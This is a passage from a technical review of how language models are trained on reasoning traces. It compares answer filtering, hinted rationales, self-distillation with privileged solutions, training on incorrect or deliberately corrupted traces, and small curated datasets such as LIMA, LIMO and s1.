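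Zelikman and colleagues noted that the hint gives access to another distribution, and suggested that it might be a better place to search for rationales. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treated the difference as a problem to correct. Their method, TRICE, aims to raise the total probability of the right answer, summed over all the traces that could lead to it. The gradient, which is the direction in which training should move the parameters, is

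∇ log p(y | x) = the average of ∇ log p(z | x) over traces z drawn from p(z | x, y)

The training traces should therefore come from the posterior, and sampling from a hinted prompt does not do that. TRICE stores one trace per question and shows the model the answer only when it writes the first one. Each time a question comes up in training, the model writes a new trace from the question alone, and this trace replaces the stored one if it reaches the right answer. The model then trains on the stored traces that have correct answers.

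Hinted traces are replaced most slowly for the questions that made hints necessary, because the model rarely solves those questions without one. On average, a replacement takes 1/p(y | x) attempts, or 50 for a question that the model solves 2% of the time. If the model never solves a question, the hinted trace stays in the training data throughout.

Phan and colleagues also tried training the hinted generator itself. In some runs it learned to write almost the same reasoning as it would without the hint, including mistakes, and then paste in the correct answer. They measured its output's divergence from the unhinted model's as 0.61 nats (a unit of information) up to the final answer and 42.5 nats from there on.

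On 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, TRICE averaged 72.8%, compared with 62.0% for STaR and 64.6% for plain answer filtering. On GSM8K, plain filtering did best with 77.9%, followed by TRICE with 74.7% and STaR with 53.5%. STaR also differs from TRICE in how it samples traces and how long it trains on each set, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hints. The researchers did not grade the reasoning.

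### A teacher who knows the solution

Knowledge of the answer can also affect training when the student writes its traces without seeing the answer. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes a trace from the problem alone. A copy of the same model, with the worked solution in its prompt, then assigns a probability to each possible next token at each point in the trace, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's.

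Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried this on five models that write long reasoning before they answer. All five became less accurate on competition maths. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 59.1% to 53.4%. A control experiment suggests that the solution caused the drop. A 1.7-billion-parameter student started at 37.2%. It rose to 39.2% when trained with a larger teacher that saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher also saw the solution. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

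The researchers found that a teacher with the solution discouraged words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often begin a check or a change of approach. Someone who knows the answer has little reason to hesitate, but a student without it needs those checks. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a similar comparison at three model sizes, where students did better by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points when their teacher saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution.

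### Methods that use the answer differently

Several methods from 2026 use answers or hints and report better results. Most of them limit how far the answer can shape the reasoning.

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a separate model to write traces from a question and its answer. Its training examples were correct traces that the original model had written without seeing the answer, so it learned to approximate the posterior over traces given the question and answer. Trained on these examples alone, it tended to ignore the answer, so Korman added a term that rewards it for telling correct traces from incorrect ones. He kept a new trace only if the original model gave the right answer after reading the question and the trace. Korman notes that a trace that merely repeats the answer would pass this check.

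The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. In one problem, the target is 244 and the numbers are 75, 7, 7 and 4. The original model failed it 32 times. Given the solution, 4 × (75 − 7 − 7), the inverse model wrote a trace that divides 244 by 4 to get 61 and then makes 61 from the other numbers. A player can try that division without knowing the solution, and the original model did so after training.

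On hard Countdown problems, this training raised the success rate of a single attempt from 8% to 19%. Plain answer filtering reached 13%, and further reinforcement learning reached 23%. The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, where the answer is a single number and gives little information about the method. Success on hard GSM8K questions rose from 7% to 15%, compared with 13% for filtering. However, accuracy over all questions fell from 82% to 76% when the training data contained only inverse traces. Korman used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and traces of at most 600 tokens, so the results may not carry over to the long traces that Lee and colleagues studied.

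In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026), one model writes the trace without access to the reference solution. A second model, the tutor, compares each finished attempt with the reference. If the attempt has failed, the tutor cuts the trace back to the last useful paragraph and inserts a hint in the first model's style. The mildest hint names the next goal, and the strongest carries out the one step where the first model is stuck. The first model then continues the trace. A trace enters the training set only if the tutor accepts the written solution in five separate judgments, which is a much stricter test than comparing final answers.

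A 4-billion-parameter student trained on these traces scored 64.4% on AIME, compared with 60.6% after training on the writer's unedited traces and 59.9% after training only on the writer's unaided successes. It averaged 1.15 out of 7 on olympiad proofs, compared with 0.97 for the student trained on unedited traces. The spliced set had 2,009 traces and the set of unaided successes only 768, so part of the spliced set's advantage over that set may come from covering more problems. Mahdavi and colleagues also note that their student had no earlier training in long reasoning, and Kaur and colleagues found that such models are harmed less when the teacher has the solution.

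Too much hinting still hurt the student's performance. When the researchers removed 219 traces in which the strongest hints had brought no progress, the student finished 927 of 1,440 proof attempts without intervention, up from 820. The student trained on unedited traces finished 1,268, but the student trained only on unaided successes finished 827, so hints cannot fully explain the shortfall.

*HEAL* also inserts hints partway through a trace, just before the sharpest rise in the teacher's uncertainty during the first third of the reasoning. It then scores each step by dividing how surprising the step is by how uncertain the answer remains. A high score marks an unexpected step that suddenly makes the answer obvious. The method discards the 20% of traces with the highest peak scores. It trains the student on unaided traces first and adds the hinted ones later.

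Goncharov and colleagues had more success with another use of the answer. They kept the teacher's correct traces unchanged. For each trace that ended in the wrong option, they gave the teacher the trace and the right option, and asked it to continue as if it had just noticed a mistake. In their toy example, a trace multiplies the sides of a 3-by-2 rectangle to find its perimeter and gets 6. The continuation identifies 6 as the area and adds the four sides to get 10.

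With a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, students trained on the corrected set averaged 52.5%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary traces. With a limit of 2,048, they averaged 52.7%, compared with 52.8%. These differences are small and come from single training runs, so the two sets were about equally good. The corrected traces avoid the drop that came with explanations written entirely from the answer, but they keep the original mistake, and SFT trains the student to reproduce it along with the correction.

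## What a model learns from flawed traces

SFT makes every step in a training trace more likely, so a student trained on flawed traces should learn to make the same mistakes. Some researchers have observed this. Others have trained students only on traces with wrong answers and seen almost as much improvement as with traces that have right answers. They conclude that the training mainly teaches a way of working, such as splitting a problem into parts and checking results, and that the student already has most of the knowledge it needs.

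### Bad steps before right answers

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) made an early case that student models copy errors. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new maths problems with solutions, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model, kept up to four different ones with correct answers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. This worked as well as training on the larger models' solutions to twice as many problems.

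When Setlur and colleagues held the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of filtered solutions from 10,000 to 50,000, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually fell. They attribute this to wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that still reached the right answer. A student model trained on many solutions in which such a step comes before a valid one may learn to write the bad step first, and may not recover from it on a new problem.

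The levelling off could have a simpler explanation, since extra solutions to the same problem are often near copies. The researchers therefore tested their own explanation directly. They looked for steps after which the model usually went on to a wrong answer, and inserted these into traces with correct answers. Every trace still ended correctly, so an answer filter would have accepted them all. The student trained on these traces did worse than the model that had generated the solutions, and the researchers often found more steps of the same kind when they read its output.

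This supports their explanation, but the researchers chose the inserted steps because they led to wrong answers, so those steps were probably more harmful than the average flaw in a filtered data set. Inserting a step also interrupts the surrounding argument, which could do damage even if the step were true.

### Using failed attempts step by step

Setlur and colleagues found a remedy in the failed attempts that an answer filter throws away. They had the model continue several times from each step of a failed attempt, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. If Q is the estimated chance of success from a given point, then

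advantage of step i = Q(after step i) − Q(after step i − 1)

A step that lowers the chance of success from 60% to 15% has an advantage of −45 percentage points.

Most of their experiments used a simpler version. They took eight failed attempts per problem and found the first step in each where the chance of success was lowest. They paired the attempt up to that step with a correct solution and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred text more probable relative to a rejected one. This gave about the same accuracy as SFT on eight times as much synthetic data. Pairing whole failed attempts with whole correct ones did not improve on SFT. That pairing penalises the good steps in a failed attempt and rewards the bad steps in a correct one.

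The method can catch a false rule that passes an answer filter if the rule leads to wrong answers on other problems. Cancelling matching digits gives the right answer for 16/64 but not for 12/24, so the step gets a low score on the second problem. A false statement that never affects an answer, such as a wrong remark about vitamin A in a question about vitamin C, never gets a low score.

### Invented names in software repairs

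Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Co-PatcheR*, found that traces with wrong answers also hurt training in software repair. They trained 14-billion-parameter models on traces mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find the faulty lines in a program, write a patch and write tests for it. For fault finding, they compared a model trained on traces filtered by answer with one trained on the same number of unfiltered traces, about 2,000 each. The model trained on filtered traces located faults much more accurately. Filtering also improved the models that wrote patches and tests.

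In a further experiment, they gave the teacher the correct patch and asked for reasoning that did not mention it. When the teacher lacked context, it invented details, such as a function that was not in the code it was given. The researchers then looked at ten issues that their model had solved before training on this reasoning but not afterwards. In six, the model failed because it used invented names.

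Ten failures are too few to show how common the problem was. But the student still learned the teacher's habit of inventing names, and a filter that checked only the patch would have accepted the teacher's reasoning because it led to a correct patch.

### Training only on wrong answers

The best evidence for the opposite view comes from traces that an answer filter rejects. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, took 3,000 competition-style maths problems and had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each. Math-Verify marked 22,222 of the 48,000 solutions correct and 25,778 incorrect. The researchers trained separate copies of four models on each set. With the standard training objective, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was:

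| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these students and a second training objective, models trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. The students had some of that accuracy before training, so the gains are more informative to compare. Incorrect traces gave 94.7% of the gain that correct traces did, though the figure is only about 79% for Llama in the table. The pattern also held with science questions for training, with another teacher, and with much longer traces.

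Yu and colleagues' behavioral hypothesis is that the student learns to organise knowledge it already has into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. If it had memorised the content of the incorrect traces, it should have got worse at the training problems. But Qwen3-4B-Base improved on those problems from about 13% to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% of the student trained on correct traces. In another experiment, students that trained only on problems they could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts improved about as much as students trained on 3,000 random problems.

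The pass@16 results fit this explanation too. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered 6.9% of benchmark questions correctly on a single attempt and 50.5% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces raised single-attempt accuracy to 26.5%, but the 16-attempt figure only to 57.5%. Training therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Traces with wrong answers may improve that reliability about as much as traces with right answers.

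The number of distinct problems made little difference either. Yu and colleagues compared training sets made from 128 attempts at each of 500 problems with sets made from 4 attempts at each of 16,000. They kept only the correct attempts from the 64,000 in each case. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four students they tested. This is consistent with the levelling off that Setlur and colleagues observed as they increased the total number of solutions, because Yu and colleagues held that number roughly constant.

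### Wrong answers from mostly right reasoning

One problem is to compute the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4 = 502. In one incorrect trace, the model wrote each fraction as (k + 1)/k, but started from k = 2 instead of k = 1 and ended at 502 instead of 501. It then cancelled correctly and got 503/2. An answer filter rejects this trace, although a student could learn the right method from it.

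Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces are nearly correct in this way, and that their conclusion applies most directly to local errors, not to reasoning that has collapsed completely. Their two sets also differ in difficulty. Problems the model solved in all 16 attempts appear only in the correct set, and problems it never solved appear only in the incorrect set. The incorrect set is also 16% larger. Either difference could have offset some of the harm from wrong steps.

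Adding incorrect traces helped less as the number of correct traces grew. With 512 correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4%, and adding five times as many incorrect ones raised this to 26.4%. A developer with few correct traces may therefore lose more by filtering than one with many.

### Damaging traces on purpose

Other researchers have deliberately damaged traces, which gives them more control over the errors. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces with correct answers. Its average over four maths benchmarks rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training instead on the same number of traces with wrong answers raised the average to 63.1%, a gain about two thirds as large.

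They then altered the correct traces, either by replacing digits at random or by changing the sequence of steps:

| Change | Mild | Heavy | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits (20%, 70%, 100%) | 64.5% | 62.0% | 2.7% |
| Shuffled steps (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Deleted steps (33%, 67%, 100%) | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Inserted steps (33%, 67%, 100%) | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

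The student still improved when 70% of the digits were random, which produced statements like 1 + 1 = 3. It did much worse when the steps were out of order, missing or mixed with others. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters more than the content of its steps. Some of the harm from inserted steps in the experiment by Setlur and colleagues may therefore have come from the interruption rather than their content.

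The experiment with random digits provides little evidence about errors that recur across traces. Random digits differ from one trace to the next, so the student can't learn a consistent false rule from them. Many of the flaws that pass an answer filter are more regular. For example, a model that divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 does so in many traces, and each one trains the student toward the same habit.

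Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, used errors that look more like reasoning. They asked a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model for completely flawed solutions to maths problems, and its solutions contained made-up formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with traces that had correct answers and trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the result. Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, varied the share of false explanations in the instruction-tuning data for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. For most of about 20,000 questions, ChatGPT had written a true explanation of the right answer and a false explanation of a wrong one.

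| Share of false traces | Gemma, MATH500 | LLaMA 2, average of all benchmarks | LLaMA 2, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 18% | 55.8% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 14% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% | 12% | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 8% | 45.7% | 19.7% |

Accuracy fell steadily in both studies. Before training, Gemma had scored 12% with no examples in the prompt, and it ended below that. LLaMA 2 ended below 25%, the score expected from random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. A model can score below chance only if it often identifies the right answer and selects another. Asked who to visit when sick, the fully corrupted model chose an engineer and praised engineers' problem-solving skills. Retraining on true explanations restored most, but not all, of its performance.

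The behavioral hypothesis can't fully explain these results. The flawed Gemma traces had the same fluent style as the sound ones, and the student predicted both about equally well at the start of training. If only style and layout mattered, the flawed traces should have worked about as well. But both studies used flawed traces with wrong answers, which an answer filter would have removed. The five-point drop with 25% flawed traces is therefore not an estimate of the harm from a 25% false-positive rate.

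Chandra and colleagues also compared human-written solutions with traces that the larger model wrote in the ordinary way. On MATH500, the small Gemma model scored 17% after training on human solutions, 19% after training on model-written traces with wrong answers, and 23% on those with right answers. They suggest that text from a similar model is easier to learn from than human text. When they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions, the score rose from 17% to 20%, so the comparison with human solutions reflects differences in wording as well as correctness.

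### Harder problems in the discarded data

An answer filter also changes which problems a student model trains on, and this can outweigh the benefit of removing errors. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this on competition programming in *OpenCodeReasoning*. They had 445,618 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 to problems with unit tests, of which 151,251 passed. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on all the solutions, one on those that passed, and one on an equal number that failed.

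| Training data | Number of solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, the student trained on failures scored 5.3 points higher than the one trained on passing solutions. The failures came from harder problems, and Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with difficulty held equal. The result therefore suggests that hard problems helped this student more than correct solutions to easy ones. It is not evidence that wrong code teaches better than right code. The researchers dropped the filter and concentrated on collecting more varied problems.

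*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, describes another case in which filtering brought little benefit. The developers of the OpenThoughts3 data set tried various ways of filtering answers, and none was significantly better than training on every answer.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report an even larger difference in *Hint Tuning*, where they trained a reasoning model to write shorter traces. On AIME 2025, the model scored 50.0% after training on 1,000 unfiltered traces and 43.3% after training on only the 421 with correct answers. On HMMT 2025, another maths competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. This evidence is weaker because the unfiltered set was more than twice as large and the filter had disproportionately removed long traces on difficult problems.

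Each test has only 30 problems, so the gap is two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. Every score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, which suggests that the model answered each question once. In the paper's main results, which average 16 answers per question, what appears to be the same model scored only 32.7% on HMMT after training on all 1,000 traces. That is close to the filtered set's 33.3%, so much of the full set's advantage on HMMT may have been luck. Before training, the model scored 73.3% on AIME, so both kinds of training made it worse on that test while shortening its answers.

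The table below compares the studies that trained on both kinds of traces. "Other traces" means incorrect traces, except in the studies by Fan and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, where it means unfiltered traces.

| Study | Correct traces | Other traces | Problems behind the other traces | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 22,222 | 25,778 | Harder on average | Nearly equal |
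| Ahmad and colleagues | 151,251 | 151,251 | Harder | Other |
| Fan and colleagues | 421 | 1,000 | Harder | Other |
| Chandra and colleagues, GSM8K | 594 | 594 | Probably harder | Other, by 1 to 2 points |
| Chandra and colleagues, Countdown | 7,131 | 7,131 | Probably similar | Correct, by 16 to 20 points |
| Li and colleagues | 4,618 | About 4,600 | Not reported | Correct, by 3 points |
| Tang and colleagues, fault finding | About 2,000 | About 2,000 | Not reported | Correct |

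The teacher rarely failed on GSM8K, so Chandra and colleagues could find incorrect traces for only 594 problems. They compared these with a random selection of correct traces, which probably came from easier problems. For Countdown, they aimed to take one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. Incorrect or unfiltered traces did best in the comparisons where they came from harder problems, so difficulty may explain much of their success.

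Developers can address this while keeping the filter, for example by sampling hard problems more often. Current projects still filter where they can. When a programming problem had tests, the *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) developers kept only traces that led to correct code. When it had none, they generally chose longer traces, assuming these contain a more thorough analysis.

### What the student already knows

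Correct traces were clearly better for Countdown and for finding software faults, so difficulty doesn't explain everything. Tang and colleagues suggest that pre-training explains the difference. Pre-training data includes many maths problems, so models mainly need maths traces to learn how to structure their reasoning. It rarely includes the tasks involved in repairing a large program, so a small model has to learn the content from the traces, and it learns wrong content if the traces are wrong.

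The Countdown results are consistent with this. The students could not solve any Countdown problems before training unless they saw examples in the prompt. They reached 34% to 38% after training on correct traces, but only 16% to 21% after training on incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues' students, by contrast, could already solve many of the maths problems when given 16 attempts.

None of these studies varied prior knowledge while keeping the task the same, so other explanations remain possible. For example, Countdown requires an exact sequence of operations, so an error anywhere can ruin the result, while a local error in a longer maths solution may leave a useful method intact. A direct test would teach one copy of a model the subject, then train both it and an untaught copy on the same flawed traces. If Tang and colleagues are right, the traces should harm the untaught copy's performance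 more.

If their explanation is right, results from school and competition maths are also a poor guide to specialised subjects. Training a small model on law or medicine is probably closer to the software case, because the model has less knowledge to counteract a false claim.

### Accuracy can survive while errors spread

All the studies of incorrect and damaged traces measured success by final answers or unit tests. Chandra and colleagues say this is because reading every output by hand is impractical. The studies therefore show that a student model can become more accurate despite flawed training data, but not that its reasoning is sound. Jiang and colleagues found that their medical student model made more reasoning errors after training, even on questions it answered correctly both before and after.

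The comparisons also don't separate sound traces from unsound ones. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with correct answers and ten with wrong answers from each of two models. Four of Gemma's correct-answer traces were fundamentally flawed, and six of its wrong-answer traces had only minor problems. If the other four wrong-answer traces were seriously flawed, each group had four seriously flawed traces. Ten traces per group are too few for a reliable rate, but they show why sorting by answer may make little difference to what a student model learns.

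One flawed trace answers a question about choosing four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, where the choice must include English and at least one maths course. The model correctly counted three programmes with English, algebra and geometry. It then counted three with English, algebra and "another math course", and three with English, geometry and "another math course". Algebra and geometry are the only maths courses, so both times it was counting the same three programmes again. The total of nine is still right because the model missed six valid programmes, three with algebra as the only maths course and three with geometry. A student model that learns to divide cases like this will often count the same ones twice.

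A flawed habit learned from training traces may hardly affect a benchmark score. SFT trains a student to match the proportions in its data. Suppose 5% of the training traces on simplifying fractions cancel matching digits and passed the filter because their answers happened to be right. A student that matches the data perfectly will cancel digits in about 5% of its attempts at similar problems. Even if the rule fails every time, accuracy on those problems falls by at most about five points, and most benchmarks contain few of them.

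The way researchers sample answers can hide the habit completely. Chandra and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so a student that uses the sound method 95% of the time will usually show only that method. Yu and colleagues sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 1.0, which can reveal rarer habits, but they would still have counted a flawed solution as a success whenever its answer was right.

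## Quantity and quality in instruction tuning

Developers who filter by final answer accept fewer traces in the hope of getting better ones. Researchers disagree about when this trade-off is worthwhile. Some report that about a thousand good examples are enough to fine-tune a model, while others report that accuracy is still rising at a million. Both can be right, partly because papers use "quality" to mean different things and partly because experiments rarely change only the number of examples.

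### What counts as quality

Quality most obviously means correctness, but an answer filter checks only the last line of a solution. Quality can also mean difficulty, which developers estimate from how often a model fails a problem or how long the solution is. Some papers mean the diversity of the problems or solutions. Others mean style, which includes layout, tone and, in reasoning traces, habits such as checking intermediate results. Quality can also depend on the student model, since an example can suit one model better than another.

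An example that is good in one sense may be poor in another. The trace that cancels the 6s in 16/64 is short and tidy, but its reasoning is wrong. Even a single property, such as diversity, can be ambiguous. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) distinguishes maths solutions that differ in wording from those that differ in approach. In one experiment, a reward model picked the best of a fixed number of solutions, and accuracy rose by 5% to more than 10% when those solutions covered four approaches instead of one.

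The same training data can improve one model and harm another, depending on how well it suits each model. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned several reasoning models on the same 1,000 traces. The average maths accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 51.6% to 57.2%, but that of Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 59.3% to 51.4%.

### LIMA and the thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), short for "Less Is More for Alignment", brought the phrase "less is more" into this debate. Alignment here means teaching a pre-trained model to respond as a helpful assistant. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers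 wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform tone.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples with machine-written responses. The two training sets differ in who or what wrote the responses as well as in size, so this comparison can't show that a smaller set is better in itself.

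Zhou and colleagues ran smaller experiments to separate these factors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on various data sets and had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of its responses from 1 to 6. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples in each case, filtering the answers raised the average rating by 0.5 points, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise it further. Training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, gave lower ratings than training on the more varied Stack Exchange questions.

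The filter in this experiment mostly selected for style. It dropped answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, answers in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers. It also required a score of at least 10 from the site's users, who presumably favour correct answers, but nobody checked the content. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether factual errors or faulty reasoning in the training data do harm.

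Zhou and colleagues explain their findings with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that alignment teaches it which style to use with people. As evidence, they report that adding 30 conversations to the 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent responses in longer conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%, and so few examples probably taught the model little besides a format.

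*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's examples with one trained on 1,000 examples from a single task, such as GSM8K. The task-specific model gave many more correct answers. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses to GSM8K problems, it more often preferred those of the LIMA-trained model, many of which were wrong. Preference ratings like those in LIMA can evidently favor style over correctness.

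### Filtering Alpaca

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, kept the same source of examples and changed only the selection. They used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 responses from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. In GPT-4's evaluations, LLaMA models trained on this subset did better than those trained on the whole set. In a human comparison on 160 prompts, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the subset won 63 times, tied 64 and lost 33.

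A random subset of about 9,000 examples gave worse results than the selected subset, so the benefit came from the selection. The researchers also trained on 3,000 and 6,000 of the selected examples. About 6,000 were enough to match the full Alpaca set, but all 9,229 did best on each of the four test sets. A smaller set therefore beat a larger one that contained many poor examples, but adding more examples of similar quality still helped.

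The benefit of filtering also depended on the test. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.9% with the full set and 38.8% with the filtered set, and the larger model scored 47.9% and 46.1%. The filtered set did better on three other benchmarks, but by less than one percentage point on each. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, the advantage was less than one task.

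Chen and colleagues found no improvement in coding skills and attributed this to the filter, which removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of all examples, and left only 85 coding examples. Selecting for rated accuracy made the data less diverse, much as filtering by final answer makes the data easier.

### LIMO and s1

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to long reasoning in *LIMO*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 maths problems with worked solutions and compared the result with training on two much larger sets. The last column shows the average of ten tests.

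| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 72.8% |

The 817 problems came from a pool of tens of millions. The researchers dropped problems that a 7-billion-parameter maths model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those on which much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, often failed. They collected solutions from people and several models, first filtered them by final answer, and then used rules and a language model to choose those with clear structure, careful explanation and frequent checks.

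Two further experiments tested parts of this recipe. In one, the researchers sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels of quality. They graded how well each solution was organised, explained and checked, not whether every step was true. Training on the best level rather than the worst raised the student's score by about 15 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 12 on MATH500. The student also wrote longer responses after training on higher-level solutions, so length may explain part of the gain.

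In the other experiment, DeepSeek-R1 solved three sets of 500 problems, each harder than the last. The student trained on solutions to the hardest set, taken from past AIME papers, scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, a gain of 16 points from the choice of problems alone. Practice on similar questions could account for some of this, but the same student also did best on MATH500, with 91.2%, even though the two easier sets came from MATH.

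*s1* (2025) describes a set of 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000. According to *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), which used a version of the set, its quality stage only removed malformed items. Later stages favoured long traces, as a sign of difficulty, and sampled across subjects. Here the comparison with the full pool is direct:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
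|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% | 7 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% | 394 |

The AIME gap is one problem out of 30, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −13 to +20 points. Training on the selected set worked about as well as training on the full set and took a small fraction of the time, but the other 58,000 examples did no detectable harm. *LIMR* (2025) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning, where training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full 8,523.

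### What the small sets leave open

The usual reply to these results is that small training sets draw out abilities the model already has. LIMO agrees, and treats knowledge from pre-training as a precondition. The older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, trained on the same 817 examples, reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500. It has the same size and architecture as the newer model, but the newer model was pre-trained on better maths and code data. This matches the behavioral hypothesis of Yu and colleagues, and suggests that a thousand examples would help much less in a subject the model hardly knows.

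A second difficulty is that the large and small sets differ in many ways besides size. OpenThoughts covers programming, science and puzzles as well as maths, its problems are easier on average than LIMO's, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote all its traces. NuminaMath's solutions are short and come from yet another source. Ye and colleagues attribute its poor result to uncurated reasoning chains, an explanation that concerns the quality of the traces rather than their number.

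Results also depend on how models are trained and scored. The data set's developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the 114,000 examples, and *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that it averaged 83.7% on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500. On the same tests, Ye and colleagues' model trained on that set averaged 70.4%, and LIMO averaged 81.3%. The two teams' results for the same data differ by 13.3 percentage points, more than the 10.9-point gap between LIMO and the large set in Ye and colleagues' comparison.

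The choice of teacher can also matter more than small differences in data selection. Guha and colleagues compared three versions of the s1 set that had the same 1,000 questions but traces from different teachers. The student scored 95.4% on MATH500 with traces from DeepSeek-R1, 93.0% with traces from Gemini, and 87.0% with traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

"Small" also describes only the training set. To find the 817 problems, Ye and colleagues ran models on a pool of tens of millions, with repeated attempts at the harder ones. This can be worthwhile because other developers can reuse the result, but a developer who starts from nothing has to include the selection in the budget.

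### Testing each step in OpenThoughts

Guha and colleagues varied one step of the process at a time to separate the effects of each change. In more than 1,000 experiments, they built sets of 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each. They scored the resulting models on eight benchmarks in maths, programming and science. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning traces except in experiments that tested the choice of teacher model.

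The source of the questions mattered, with average scores differing by 17.2 percentage points between the best and worst of 27 sources of programming questions. Mixing many sources made the results worse. Programming questions from the two best sources gave an average of 41.3%, compared with 36.4% for a mixture of the best 16, so greater diversity did not make up for weaker questions. In maths and programming, selecting harder questions, or questions to which a model gave longer responses, added 4 to 6 points over random selection.

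They next compared many questions with one answer each against fewer questions with several answers. At 16 answers per question, a set of 31,600 examples needs only about 2,000 questions. In science, after removing exact duplicates, 16 answers per question gave an average of 36.2%, compared with 35.0% for one answer. The differences were also small in programming, while four answers per question worked best in maths. As in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the number of distinct problems mattered little when each had several answers. They chose 16 answers per question throughout because this produces a large data set from a limited supply of good questions.

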